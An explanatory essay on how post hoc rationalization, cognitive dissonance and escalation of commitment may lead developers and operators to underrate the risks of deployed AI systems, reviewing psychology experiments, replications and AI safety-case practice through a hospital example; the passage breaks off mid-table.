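# Post hoc rationalization and the honest risk assessment of deployed AI

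## What it would mean for insiders to underrate an AI system's risks

Post hoc rationalization means forming reasons for a choice after making it, and then treating them as the reasons that justified it. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, often using small choices, such as between a toaster and a radio. It matters for AI because the people who build an AI system, approve its release or come to depend on it must often also judge how risky it is. If their earlier choices bias their judgment, the risk estimates that everyone else relies on may be too low.

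Suppose that two years ago a hospital committee of doctors and managers chose an AI system that scores every inpatient's risk of sudden deterioration. Nurses now plan their rounds by the scores, and the hospital has dropped the manual checks it used before. One morning a nurse reports that a patient collapsed after six hours of low scores. The committee has to decide whether this was a stray miss, of the kind any such system produces, or the first sign of a serious fault. Its members know the system better than anyone else in the hospital, but they also chose it, defended its cost, and would have to rebuild the wards' routine if they dropped it.

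The committee members are insiders, which here means people who built, approved or depend on the AI system under assessment. Insiders include operators, the people and organisations that use a deployed system in their own work. An outside reviewer had no part in the decision and does not depend on the system.

### Rationalization, lying, ignorance and error

In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) describes rationalization as the reverse of rational action. A rational agent uses beliefs and desires to work out what to do, whereas a rationalizer acts first and then finds the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible. Sometimes people do this only to justify themselves to others. In the cases Cushman finds hard to explain, they come to believe the story themselves. For example, a lottery ticket seems more likely to win once they have bought it.

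A liar on the hospital committee would report a low risk while believing in a higher one. An ignorant member would never have heard of the nurse's report. A member who made an honest error would have read the report and weighed it impartially, but reached the wrong conclusion. A rationalizer has the evidence and sincerely believes the conclusion, but reached it through reasons selected partly to fit the earlier choice. The difference affects which remedies work. Penalties for false statements may deter a liar but have no effect on a sincere person, and extra information cures ignorance but may only give a rationalizer more material for defending the choice.

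Cushman also makes an argument that favours the insiders. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct and social norms, which carry information that conscious reasoning lacks. An infant who instinctively pulls back from a ledge can correctly conclude that heights are dangerous, even though that belief didn't cause the movement. Similarly, a nurse who has drifted into trusting the scores may have a habit that reflects the experience of hundreds of shifts. *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020), a reply to Cushman, objects that justifying a past action is not the central form of rationalization and that his account obscures some of its harms. In the hospital's case, the argument seems weak for a different reason. It works only where something useful shaped the behaviour, and the committee signed the contract before anybody on the wards had seen the system work.

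Motivated reasoning is the wider practice of weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, whether before or after a choice. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the standard account by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People with directional goals still can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they can build one. But their goal biases which memories they search and which rules they apply as they build it. Because they don't notice this selection, they keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase, calls an "illusion of objectivity".

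The rules they use can be sound. In one experiment that Kunda reviews, subjects read about a hit-and-run in which a witness said that the car was green, and they also learned what share of the cars were green. People usually ignore that second figure. Subjects asked to answer as the green car company's lawyer used it, and when it was low, they gave much lower estimates of the chance that the car was green. Kunda allows that they may simply have thought harder. Still, people can base a low estimate on sound statistics that they would have ignored if a high estimate had suited them.

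Reading the evidence carefully doesn't prevent bias either. When Sherman and Kunda gave people a detailed study linking caffeine to a serious disease, heavy caffeine consumers could tell its stronger methods from its weaker ones, yet they rated the methods as less sound overall than light consumers did. Accountability helps with some biases, but in experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people who expected to justify their judgments to others showed less bias only if they learned of this before they saw the evidence. If the hospital's director demands a full justification after the committee has read the nurse's report, the demand probably comes too late to reduce bias in how the committee judges that report.

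### Who does the judging

Two kinds of assessment require a judgment of risk, and insiders normally carry out both. In a deployment review, they decide whether an AI system may be released or kept in use. In an incident evaluation, which follows harm or a near miss, they examine what went wrong and what the event shows about risk.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards, decides whether to accept it, and records its justification, along with foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. It "may" ask outside experts for input. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. After an incident, OpenAI's own response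 teams look for the root cause. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, similarly requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident itself, assess the risk and take corrective action, while cooperating with the authorities.

There is an obvious case for relying on a developer's assessment of its own system, since the developer has the logs, the test results and the people who can read them. Outsiders have had much less to work with. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, an evaluation group that wants deeper access for itself, reports that until recently outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo and three other organisations began to assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company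 under an arrangement announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

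Developers increasingly put their reasoning into a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any of the company's most advanced reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, and treated full safety cases as something to build towards. The task of arguing that a system is safe gives an employee a directional goal. To counter it, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend challengers, some of them from outside the company, whose explicit aim is to find flaws in the developer's argument. They assume that developers have "inevitable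 blindspots" about their own systems. That is plausible but needs evidence, and the right sort is harder to get than it looks.

### Four routes to a low estimate

Suppose the hospital's committee puts the chance of a serious fault at 5%, and doctors at a hospital without the system put it at 20%. This gap alone doesn't show bias, because reliance on a system and low perceived risk can occur together for at least four reasons.

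The people who adopted the system may be those who already saw little risk in it. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joined them rather than what happened to them afterwards. In an old study, for example, smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less convincing than non-smokers did. This could reflect motivated disbelief, but Kunda notes that the smokers may have thought smoking fairly safe before the report came out.

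The committee may instead have learned something from two years of checking the scores against real patients. The other hospital's doctors lack that evidence, and if the system has done well, 5% may be the better estimate. But experience can also mislead, because a fault that appears once in three years will probably not appear in two years of use. Staff can also slide into normalization of deviance, gradually accepting warning signs as normal because nothing bad has happened so far.

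Members may also hide what they think. Someone who privately puts the risk at 20% may say 5% because the hospital's reputation, or someone's career, depends on the system. Finally, members may have rationalized, meaning that their commitment to the system itself lowered their estimate of the risk.

Kunda tried to separate motive from prior belief in a 1987 study. Her subjects read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. Men showed no such gap, although they presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine. This is much better evidence than the smoking study, but it still isn't an experiment on commitment, because Kunda didn't randomly assign how much caffeine the women consumed. She concedes that studies of this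 type, as a group, can be explained without motive, but adds that the few researchers who tried to rule out prior beliefs got similar results.

To tell the four explanations apart, a researcher would want risk estimates from before and after the commitment, and an experiment that assigns responsibility at random. In the hospital's case, the experimenter could give two groups of doctors the same file on the system, tell one group that they had approved it and the other that a predecessor had, and collect their risk estimates anonymously. The four explanations predict different results in this experiment.

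| Explanation | Estimate before commitment | Estimate after commitment | Random responsibility, same file, anonymous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already low | About the same | No gap between the groups |
| Learning | Higher | Falls as experience of the system builds up | No gap |
| Concealment | Higher in private | Low in public, still higher in private | No gap, though one may appear if the answers are public |
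| Rationalization | Higher | Falls without new evidence | The responsible group gives lower estimates |

Before-and-after figures alone can't distinguish learning from rationalization, since either could lower the committee's risk estimate. Timing helps a little, because if the estimate drops between the signing of the contract and the first day of use, experience on the wards can't be the cause.

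Even if a well-controlled experiment found a gap between the two groups' estimates, it would not show which group was wrong. The responsible doctors might be too calm, or the others too nervous. To find out, the researcher needs to compare the estimates with outcomes across many systems. If the committee gave one system a 10% chance of a serious fault and it turns out to have one, the estimate may still have been reasonable. Across a hundred systems with that estimate, about ten should have a serious fault, and if thirty do, the estimators were underrating the risk.

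Little work of this kind exists for AI. Davies and Roy-Stang, in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), reviewed biases that could distort the judgments of developers, safety researchers and policymakers, and suggested experiments to test whether they do. The paper doesn't measure these biases in working AI teams.

### How small discounts add up

A hypothetical calculation shows how far a sincere person's judgment can drift. Suppose the hospital's committee initially estimates a 10% chance that the system has a serious fault. Over the next few months, three independent warnings arrive, each three times as likely to appear if the fault exists as if it doesn't.

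Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to apply using odds. A 10% chance of the fault is odds of 1 to 9. Each warning triples the odds, so they rise to 3 to 9, then 9 to 9, then 27 to 9. The probability of the fault therefore rises to 25%, then 50%, then 75%.

A committee might instead find an explanation for each warning as it comes. The first patient had a rare condition, a sensor may have been loose in the second case, and a new member of staff may have entered the data late in the third. These explanations are plausible, and the committee still gives each warning some weight, but it treats each as 1.2 times likelier if the fault exists, instead of three times. The probability of a fault then rises from 10% to about 12%, 14% and 16%. If the hospital's rule is to suspend the system once the probability reaches 50%, this committee would need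 thirteen warnings to suspend it, when proper updating would require only two.

An auditor who read the minutes would find three short discussions, each ending in a reasonable remark about sensors or staffing. No single step looks dishonest. The problem is the pattern, which is visible only when someone compares all three.

The insiders might be right. If the sensor was loose, the second warning deserved less weight, and an outside reviewer who didn't know about the sensor would overrate the risk. A better sign of bias would be if the committee checked less carefully for loose sensors when the scores were good. Kunda describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups found more fault with the methods of the study that contradicted their view, and they cited recognized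 flaws such as small samples and missing controls. She notes that this may also have been because that study seemed less plausible to them, given what they already believed.

The same arithmetic applies to safety cases. Barrett and colleagues analyzed a fragment of one with seven components, which they treated as independent and all necessary for the conclusion. They found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole is only about 70%. A team could therefore make a doubtful case look strong by rounding up its confidence in each component by about four points, which hardly anyone would notice.

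Psychologists have offered several explanations for why an earlier choice would produce this kind of rounding. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's own conduct, and a person can relieve it by changing a belief. In self-perception, people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an observer would, without any discomfort. A committee that sees itself relying on the scores therefore concludes that it must think them safe. Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing an investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing, so it concerns conduct more than belief.

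## How people's beliefs change after they act

The psychologist Leon Festinger set out the theory of cognitive dissonance in a 1957 book. He used "cognition" to mean anything a person knows or believes, including knowledge of their own actions. A member of the hospital committee who knows they voted for the system and suspects it misses dying patients holds two cognitions that clash.

The theory gives a rough formula for dissonance, D / (D + C). It is calculated relative to the cognition that is hardest to change, which is usually the one about behaviour, since people can't undo an act such as a vote. D is the total importance of the beliefs that clash with that cognition, and C is the total importance of the beliefs that support it. Suppose that the committee member's worry about missed patients and the system's benefits each have a weight of 6, so that her dissonance is one half. If she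 persuades herself that the benefits deserve a weight of 12, her dissonance falls to one third. It also falls to one third if she decides that misses are rare and halves the weight of her worry.

Only the second of these changes lowers her estimate of the risk. She could also campaign to bring back the manual checks, which would make the ward safer and give her less to worry about. Dissonance theory predicts that insiders will reduce their discomfort in whichever way is easiest, which need not mean underrating the risk. But for most people, it is easier to lower an uncertain estimate than to rebuild a ward's routine.

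Later researchers narrowed the theory. According to *Cognitive Dissonance*, a teaching chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, psychologists in the 1960s came to believe that people change their attitudes only if they feel they chose to act. Many added that people must also feel responsible for the consequences. Someone who acted under orders already has an excuse, so on this version, a nurse whose manager told her to use the system is at much less risk of rationalizing than a committee member who voted for it.

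In the mid-1960s, Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory as a rival to cognitive dissonance theory. It holds that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour. For example, a man asked whether he likes brown bread may reply that he must, since he is always eating it. People take circumstances into account, so he would conclude less from his habit if his doctor had ordered him to eat the bread. They rely on such inferences most when they have no firm opinion to begin with.

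This theory applies to people whom dissonance theory leaves out. The nurse never chose the system, but she decides on every shift whether to double-check a low score. If she started with no view on its safety and notices after a month that she rarely double-checks, she may conclude that she must think it is safe. She can reach this conclusion without feeling any conflict. A committee member who remembers having strong doubts should be less likely to make this kind of inference but more likely to feel dissonance.

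### The early experiments

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had 71 male students spend an hour loading spools onto a tray and giving wooden pegs quarter turns. The experimenter then told some of them that his assistant had failed to turn up, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards, an interviewer asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The researchers excluded 11 students' data, mostly because the students were suspicious or didn't go along with the request, which left 20 in each group.

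Students who had not lied rated the tasks −0.45 on average, compared with −0.05 for those paid $20 to lie and +1.35 for those paid $1. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 justified the lie, whereas students paid only $1 had to reduce their dissonance by deciding that the tasks weren't so bad.

The interviewer also asked how scientifically important the experiment was. The $1 group again gave a higher average rating, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This result gets much less attention than the one on enjoyment, though the question is closer to the kind a risk assessor has to answer.

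In 1967 Bem showed that the main result could be explained without discomfort. He played 75 students a recorded description of a participant in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment and asked them to estimate how much the man had enjoyed the tasks. The average estimate was +0.52 among the third who heard about a man paid $1 to lie, −1.96 among the third who heard about one paid $20, and −1.56 among the third who heard about one who told no lie. The students had no dissonance to reduce, but they reproduced the pattern by reasoning that a man who praises a task for $1 probably means it.

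The simulation shows that such an inference could produce the result, but not that the original students made it. Unlike Bem's listeners, those students had just sat through the hour of pegs. The inference also depends on what people pay attention to. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who focused on the person explained the behaviour by the person's own motives, while those who focused on the situation explained it by outside pressures.

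If discomfort drives people to change their beliefs, those who blame the discomfort on something else should have no reason to change them. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested this in 1974. They gave students a pill that contained only milk powder, and told some that it would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and the rest that it would have no effect. The students then wrote essays in favour of a ban they opposed, on inflammatory speakers on campus. Only some of them could refuse.

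Among students who had a choice and expected no effect from the pill, support for the ban averaged 9.1 on a 31-point scale. The average was only 3.4 among those who thought the pill was making them tense, about the same as among students who had no choice. It was 13.4 among those who thought the pill should have relaxed them, presumably because they felt tense anyway and attributed the tension to the essay. Self-perception theory doesn't easily explain these results, since a pill that supposedly causes tension shouldn't change what a student infers from having written an essay.

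Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that dissonance theory and self-perception theory are both right but apply to different situations. They asked students which political positions they could accept and which they rejected, and had them write an essay supporting a position of one kind or the other. Some of the students who wrote by choice could blame any tension on the small booth they were sitting in. When students argued for a position they rejected, having this excuse eliminated the attitude change, as dissonance theory predicts. When they argued for an acceptable position more extreme than their own, their attitudes shifted with or without the excuse, as self-perception theory predicts.

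If that division is correct, it covers most people involved with a deployed AI system. A manager who approved a release against their own judgment would feel dissonance, while an engineer mildly in favour of it would come to approve more strongly from seeing themselves defend it. But the evidence is thin. Zanna and Cooper had about ten students in each condition, and Fazio and colleagues had eight.

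### Choosing between two appliances

Much of the work on choice comes from an experimental design that Jack Brehm published in 1956. He asked women to rate eight household products, such as a toaster and a radio, and then to choose one of two as a gift. When they rated the products again, they rated the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. The gap widened most when the first ratings were close, which made the choice hard. Women who received a product without choosing it did not change their ratings in this way. For half a century psychologists took this widening gap as a sign that people justify their choices.

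In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the gap between the ratings would widen even if choosing had no effect on anybody. Suppose a woman's true liking is 5.5 for a toaster and 4.5 for a radio, but ratings are a little random and she gives both a 5. The experimenter offers her these two because their ratings are equal, and she picks the toaster because she prefers it. When she rates them again, the best guess is that she will give 5.5 and 4.5. The gap would then have grown by a point without any change in her liking for either product, because her first ratings missed a preference that her choice revealed.

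Chen and Risen showed this by having some people rate the items twice before choosing between them. From the first rating to the second, the gap between the items still widened in favour of the one people went on to choose. The choice couldn't have caused this, because it came after both ratings.

Observers can make the same mistake about insiders who approve an AI system. If the insiders rate the system as safer a month after approving it than they did on a form beforehand, the form may have been a noisy record of what they already thought. The shift can then look like rationalization even though nobody has changed their mind.

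Researchers then looked for designs in which the choice can't reveal an existing preference. In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too fast to see consciously, and asked them to pick one. The screen showed only meaningless symbols. The researchers then told people which destination they had "chosen". People's ratings of that destination rose, but not when they believed a computer had made the choice.

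Johansson and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces and sometimes secretly swapped their choice for the face they had rejected. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps. When they saw the same pairs again, they were more likely to pick the face they had wrongly believed was their choice, and they rated it as more attractive. They had originally chosen the other face, so Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply.

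In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined the studies that avoid the artefact and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. This modest effect suggests that choosing does change what people like. The designs that isolate the effect best also remove every good reason for the choice, so they are unlike the approval of an AI system after months of tests.

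### The 2024 replication

In Zanna and Cooper's design, and in many later ones, people argue against their own view either by choice or under instruction. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest dissonance study so far, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The researchers submitted the design and main analyses for approval before collecting data. They based the design on a 1983 experiment in which Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect, 2.4 standard deviations, with ten students in each condition.

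Most of the laboratories told students that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees. A third of the students were told to write arguments for it. Another third were asked to do the same, but were reminded that taking part was "completely up to you" and signed a form to confirm that they understood this. The remaining students were also free to refuse, but wrote about other policies that a future committee might look into. At nearly all the laboratories, students had given their opinion on fees in a survey at least a week earlier. The average results were as follows.

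| Group | Felt free to decline (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change since the survey | Felt uncomfortable (1–5) | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, by choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, under instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, by choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

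The reminder made students feel freer to decline, as intended, but it made no difference to their attitudes. The estimated effect of choice on attitude change was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.11), compared with 0.81 in an earlier meta-analysis of this kind of experiment.

Students who chose to write in favour of the policy ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than those who wrote about other policies, and their change since the survey was 0.31 standard deviations larger. The essay made them about half a point more favourable on a nine-point scale, but they still opposed the rise. The comparison group also became about half a point more favourable, for reasons unrelated to arguing against their own view. Without that group, the essay's effect would have looked twice as large as it was.

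Students are free to ignore the essay instructions, and researchers had usually excluded those who did. Vaidis and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because students with the strongest views are the most likely to defy the instructions and the least likely to change their minds, so excluding them can create a false effect. The pattern was the same when they excluded these students. The results also did not differ significantly between laboratories, several of which had found the classic effect in the past.

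#### The critics and the reply

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, psychologists who have studied dissonance for decades, objected that the students under instruction never felt they lacked a choice, since their average rating of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale. If they felt moderately free, dissonance theory would predict that they too would change their attitudes. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column on the site QOSHE, they also argue that the team chose a poor study to replicate, because only one of the two experiments in the 1983 paper had produced the attitude change. They add that other methods have produced a great deal of evidence for the theory, and they cite a language model that changed its stated attitudes after writing an essay.

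Pauer, Linne and Erb, in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), reanalyzed the data by how free the students said they had felt, instead of by which group they were in. Students who wrote in favour of the policy moved towards it only if they reported a high degree of choice. On this reading, feeling free to choose does matter, but the experimenters' reminder was a weak way of creating that feeling.

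Several members of the team replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). They accepted that students under instruction had felt freer than in most earlier studies. But nine earlier studies, whose authors all interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory, had reported an even stronger sense of freedom in the low-choice group. Sleegers and colleagues also pointed out that Pauer, Linne and Erb had found a correlation, which may not be causal. A student who hates the idea of higher fees may both feel less free when writing in favour of them and be harder to persuade. Feelings of choice were also linked to less favourable attitudes among students who wrote about other policies, which dissonance theory doesn't explain.

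Critics had also suggested that a short filler task at the start had distracted students from the conflict. The team answered that if such a small task can eliminate dissonance, people should rarely feel it in ordinary life, because they are almost always doing something else. This seems right, and it matters for AI developers, who also do many small tasks during a working day.

The reply's most damaging evidence is about the older studies. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 studies of this type that manipulated choice. The median study had 13.5 participants per condition, and the largest had 70. A study would need 86 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of average size for social psychology. None of the earlier studies had a preregistered analysis. When small studies almost always report success, many failures probably went unpublished.

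The critics have a fair point about the low-choice group, and the replication doesn't refute dissonance theory as a whole, as the researchers who ran it agree. But the reminder raised students' sense of freedom by two points on a nine-point scale. If freedom matters as much as the older studies indicated, that increase should have produced at least a small difference in attitudes among thousands of people.

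#### Which theory fits

Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others, and they changed their attitudes, whether or not anyone had reminded them that they could refuse. These results fit Festinger's original version of dissonance theory better than the version that requires choice.

Vaidis and colleagues take the discomfort as evidence against self-perception theory, which doesn't involve any. The absence of a choice effect also counts against Bem's theory, which predicts that people infer more from what they do freely than from what they do under instruction. But the discomfort may not have caused the change in attitude. In an exploratory analysis of the students who had written in favour of the policy, those who felt most uncomfortable ended up less favourable to it than the rest, and the data didn't support the idea that discomfort led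 to the shift. This is hard to interpret because students reported their feelings after giving their attitudes, when the discomfort might already have eased.

A third explanation is self-persuasion. People who spend five minutes thinking of arguments for a fee rise may find some of them convincing. This doesn't require discomfort or choice, and the experiment can't rule it out because the comparison group wrote no arguments about fees. It seems to me to explain the result at least as well as dissonance does.

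Either way, the result matters for safety cases. An employee who writes the case that a system is safe spends far longer than five minutes arguing one side, and the replication gives no reason to think that being assigned the task by a manager keeps the employee's beliefs from changing.

### Workers who talk themselves out of danger

These experiments measured only changes in attitude. In *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens worked out what could follow if people changed their beliefs about a physical danger. They assumed that people prefer some beliefs to others, have some control over what they believe, and tend to keep a belief once they have adopted it.

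In a simplified version of their model, a worker takes a hazardous job that lasts for two periods. In the first period no protection exists. In the second, safety equipment that removes the danger comes on sale. The model uses these quantities:

- q is the true chance of an accident in each period, and q* is the chance that the worker chooses to believe, anywhere from zero to q.
- c_a is the cost of an accident to the worker, and c_s is the price of the equipment.
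- c_f is the cost of living with fear for a worker who believes the true risk. Fear shrinks in proportion to belief, so its actual cost is c_f × q*/q.

The equipment is worth buying if its cost, c_s, is less than the expected loss from an accident, q × c_a. But the worker acts on the believed risk, q*, and buys only if c_s is less than q* × c_a plus the cost of fear. A worker who wants to be sure of buying the equipment later must therefore stay at least somewhat afraid now. The lowest belief that is enough for the worker to buy is q* = q × c_s / (q × c_a + c_f), and the cost of fear in the first period is then c_f × c_s / (q × c_a + c_f).

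The alternative is to believe that there is no danger. That removes the fear, but the worker will then see no point in the equipment and will run the full risk in the second period. Self-deception is the cheaper option when

c_s + c_f × c_s / (q × c_a + c_f) > q × c_a.

Suppose the true chance of an accident is 10% and an accident costs the worker $10,000, so the expected loss is $1,000 per period. The equipment costs $900, and fear at the true level of risk costs $500. To buy the equipment later, the worker has to believe the risk is at least 6%, which costs $300 in fear and brings the total to $1,200. Believing the job is safe costs only the $1,000 expected loss from going unprotected. The first period's accident risk is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The worker therefore chooses to feel safe and later turns down equipment that was worth buying.

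If the equipment cost $600, the worker would need to believe in a risk of only 4%, and the total would be $800. The worker would then buy it, while still believing the risk was less than half its true level. Above $750, the worker wouldn't buy it. Without fear, the worker would buy any equipment that cost less than $1,000, so at prices between $750 and $1,000, the worker goes without needed protection.

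Akerlof and Dickens used this result to defend safety laws. If the law requires the $900 equipment, the worker can feel perfectly safe in the first period and still have protection in the second, at a total cost of $900 instead of $1,000. The law makes the worker better off without changing anyone's mind about the danger. A similar rule at the hospital would require manual checks whatever the committee thought of the system.

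The model derives the consequences of its assumptions and offers no evidence that workers behave this way. Its worker knows the true risk, picks a more comfortable belief, and then forgets having done so, which is a strange thing for a mind to do. The worker also differs from most insiders in being harmed by the accident, which limits self-deception in the model. On the committee, the members get the relief from worry and the patients suffer most of the harm, so the members have less to lose from a false belief.

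Cushman's defence of learning from habit applies to a worker who has become calm around a machine after walking past it every day for ten years without incident. That calm is evidence about the machine, unlike the calm of the worker in Akerlof and Dickens's model, which comes only from the wish to avoid fear.

Which description fits a nurse who trusts the risk scores depends on the feedback that formed her habit. If she hears about every patient who collapsed after a low score, her trust probably reflects how well the system works. If those patients go to intensive care and nobody tells her what happened, she has mostly learned that skipping the manual check saves time. Similarly, an engineer who sees reports of failures can learn from having relied on a model, but one who sees only that the product shipped on schedule learns only that relying on the model did not delay it.

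### From attitudes to risk estimates

No participant in these experiments estimated a technical risk. The students judged whether a task was fun or whether fees should rise, and the shoppers judged how much they wanted a toaster. The experimenters had no correct answer to check these judgments against. But the chance that a monitoring system misses a deteriorating patient has a true value, even if nobody knows it yet, and test results and incident reports limit what a sensible person can claim about it.

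That could make insiders harder to sway than students, particularly if the data are clear and colleagues will challenge a bad estimate. Festinger and Carlsmith's weaker result on scientific importance is a small hint of this. But data on rare failures are seldom clear, and experts can draw on more material than students can to argue for the answer they want. We can't tell from the experiments which tendency is stronger.

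The size of the effect doesn't carry over to risk estimates either, because half a point on a nine-point scale of support for tuition fees has no equivalent in percentage points of risk. The effect was also measured minutes after people wrote a short essay, whereas an insider may defend a system for years and get bad news about it along the way. Experiments on responsibility for failing investments are closer to that situation, because participants see evidence that their own earlier decision is going wrong.

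## Why people continue with a failing decision

In 1976 Barry Staw, a researcher in organisational behaviour, published an experiment that became the standard test of escalation of commitment. Business students played a financial executive at a company with falling income. They chose one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, to receive $10 million in extra development money. They then saw how both divisions had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between them however they liked.

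Staw randomly assigned half of the students to make the first decision themselves, and the other half read that someone else had made it. In each half, randomly chosen students learned that the division given the extra money had kept losing money while the other division had become profitable. The rest learned the opposite.

The students who had picked a division themselves and then got bad news gave it an average of about $13 million of the $20 million. The other three groups gave the originally chosen division roughly $8 million to $9.5 million. Being responsible for the original choice added more than $3 million after bad news but less than $1 million after good news.

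Staw concluded that the students were trying to justify a decision that had turned out badly, which only one of the four groups had reason to do. His argument depends on an interaction, meaning that the effect of bad news depended on whether the students had made the first decision themselves. If people just gave more money to struggling divisions, bad news would have the same effect whoever had made that decision. Nor can the pattern be explained by people having more faith in their own choices, because responsibility would then add about as much after good news as after bad.

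But Staw also asked the students who made the first decision to write a brief justification, so responsibility wasn't the only difference between them and the other students. Writing the justification could have contributed to the effect through self-persuasion, as it may have in the tuition-fee experiment.

### Later replications

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), repeated the experiment with 365 mostly young Polish speakers. They translated Staw's text but left out the written justification. Responsibility made no difference, whether the news was good or bad. Participants gave more money to a division that was doing well.

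This sample was about 50% larger than Staw's, large enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.26 standard deviations between two halves of the participants. But in Staw's pattern, one group out of four stands out, and that group would have to exceed the others by about half a standard deviation for a sample of this size to show the interaction reliably. The researchers removed people who finished very quickly or very slowly, but they included no attention checks.

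Other attempts have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Polish study as a failure and a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw's result.

The broader literature looks more favourable. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analytic review of more than 160 studies, found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. Economists call such spending a sunk cost if nobody can recover it. But Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which the same people showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical stories and the reverse effect in a task that measured their behaviour.

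A meta-analysis also can't fully correct for failed studies that nobody published. In the dissonance research, the large replication found almost none of the choice effect that an earlier meta-analysis had reported. Escalation probably occurs in some conditions, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that the effect is large or that everyone responsible for a failing decision will escalate.

### Four explanations

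Staw's explanation, self-justification, comes from dissonance theory. Someone who chose a failing project can reduce the discomfort of an apparent mistake by investing more, in the hope of proving the choice right.

A second explanation uses prospect theory, in which people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Suppose that dropping a project means a certain loss of $800,000, while continuing gives a 20% chance of losing nothing and an 80% chance of losing $1.1 million. Continuing is worse on average, with an expected loss of $880,000. But someone who thinks of the $800,000 as a loss may take the gamble anyway. A person who wasn't involved in the first decision may not see the situation as a loss.

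Managers may also continue for the sake of their careers, without deceiving themselves about the product. A manager who knows that it is failing may keep it going because cancelling it would mean admitting a mistake, whereas the failure might not become obvious until after a promotion. Persistence can even help their reputation, since observers in recent experiments trusted people who stuck with a failing course more than people who dropped it.

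Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, proposed a fourth explanation, that people continue because they still prefer the option. In experiments like Staw's, people who make the first decision usually prefer the division they chose, whereas only some of those who inherit a decision would have made the same choice.

Suppose that students who prefer consumer products give that division $12 million, and students who prefer industrial products give the consumer products division only $8 million. Students who chose consumer products themselves will give it $12 million. Students who inherited that decision will give it $10 million on average if their preferences are evenly split. The $2 million gap looks like an effect of responsibility, even though nobody is justifying an earlier choice. Chen and Risen raised a similar objection to the appliance studies.

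In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that responsibility for the first decision had no effect beyond that of preferring the chosen option. Participants who hadn't made the decision but preferred the same option reinvested about as much, and persisted about as long, as those who had made it.

The four explanations make different predictions about which remedies would work.

| Explanation | Why the person continues | Effect of a replacement who likes the project | Effect of removing career consequences |
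|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | To show that the first decision was right | Less persistence | Little change |
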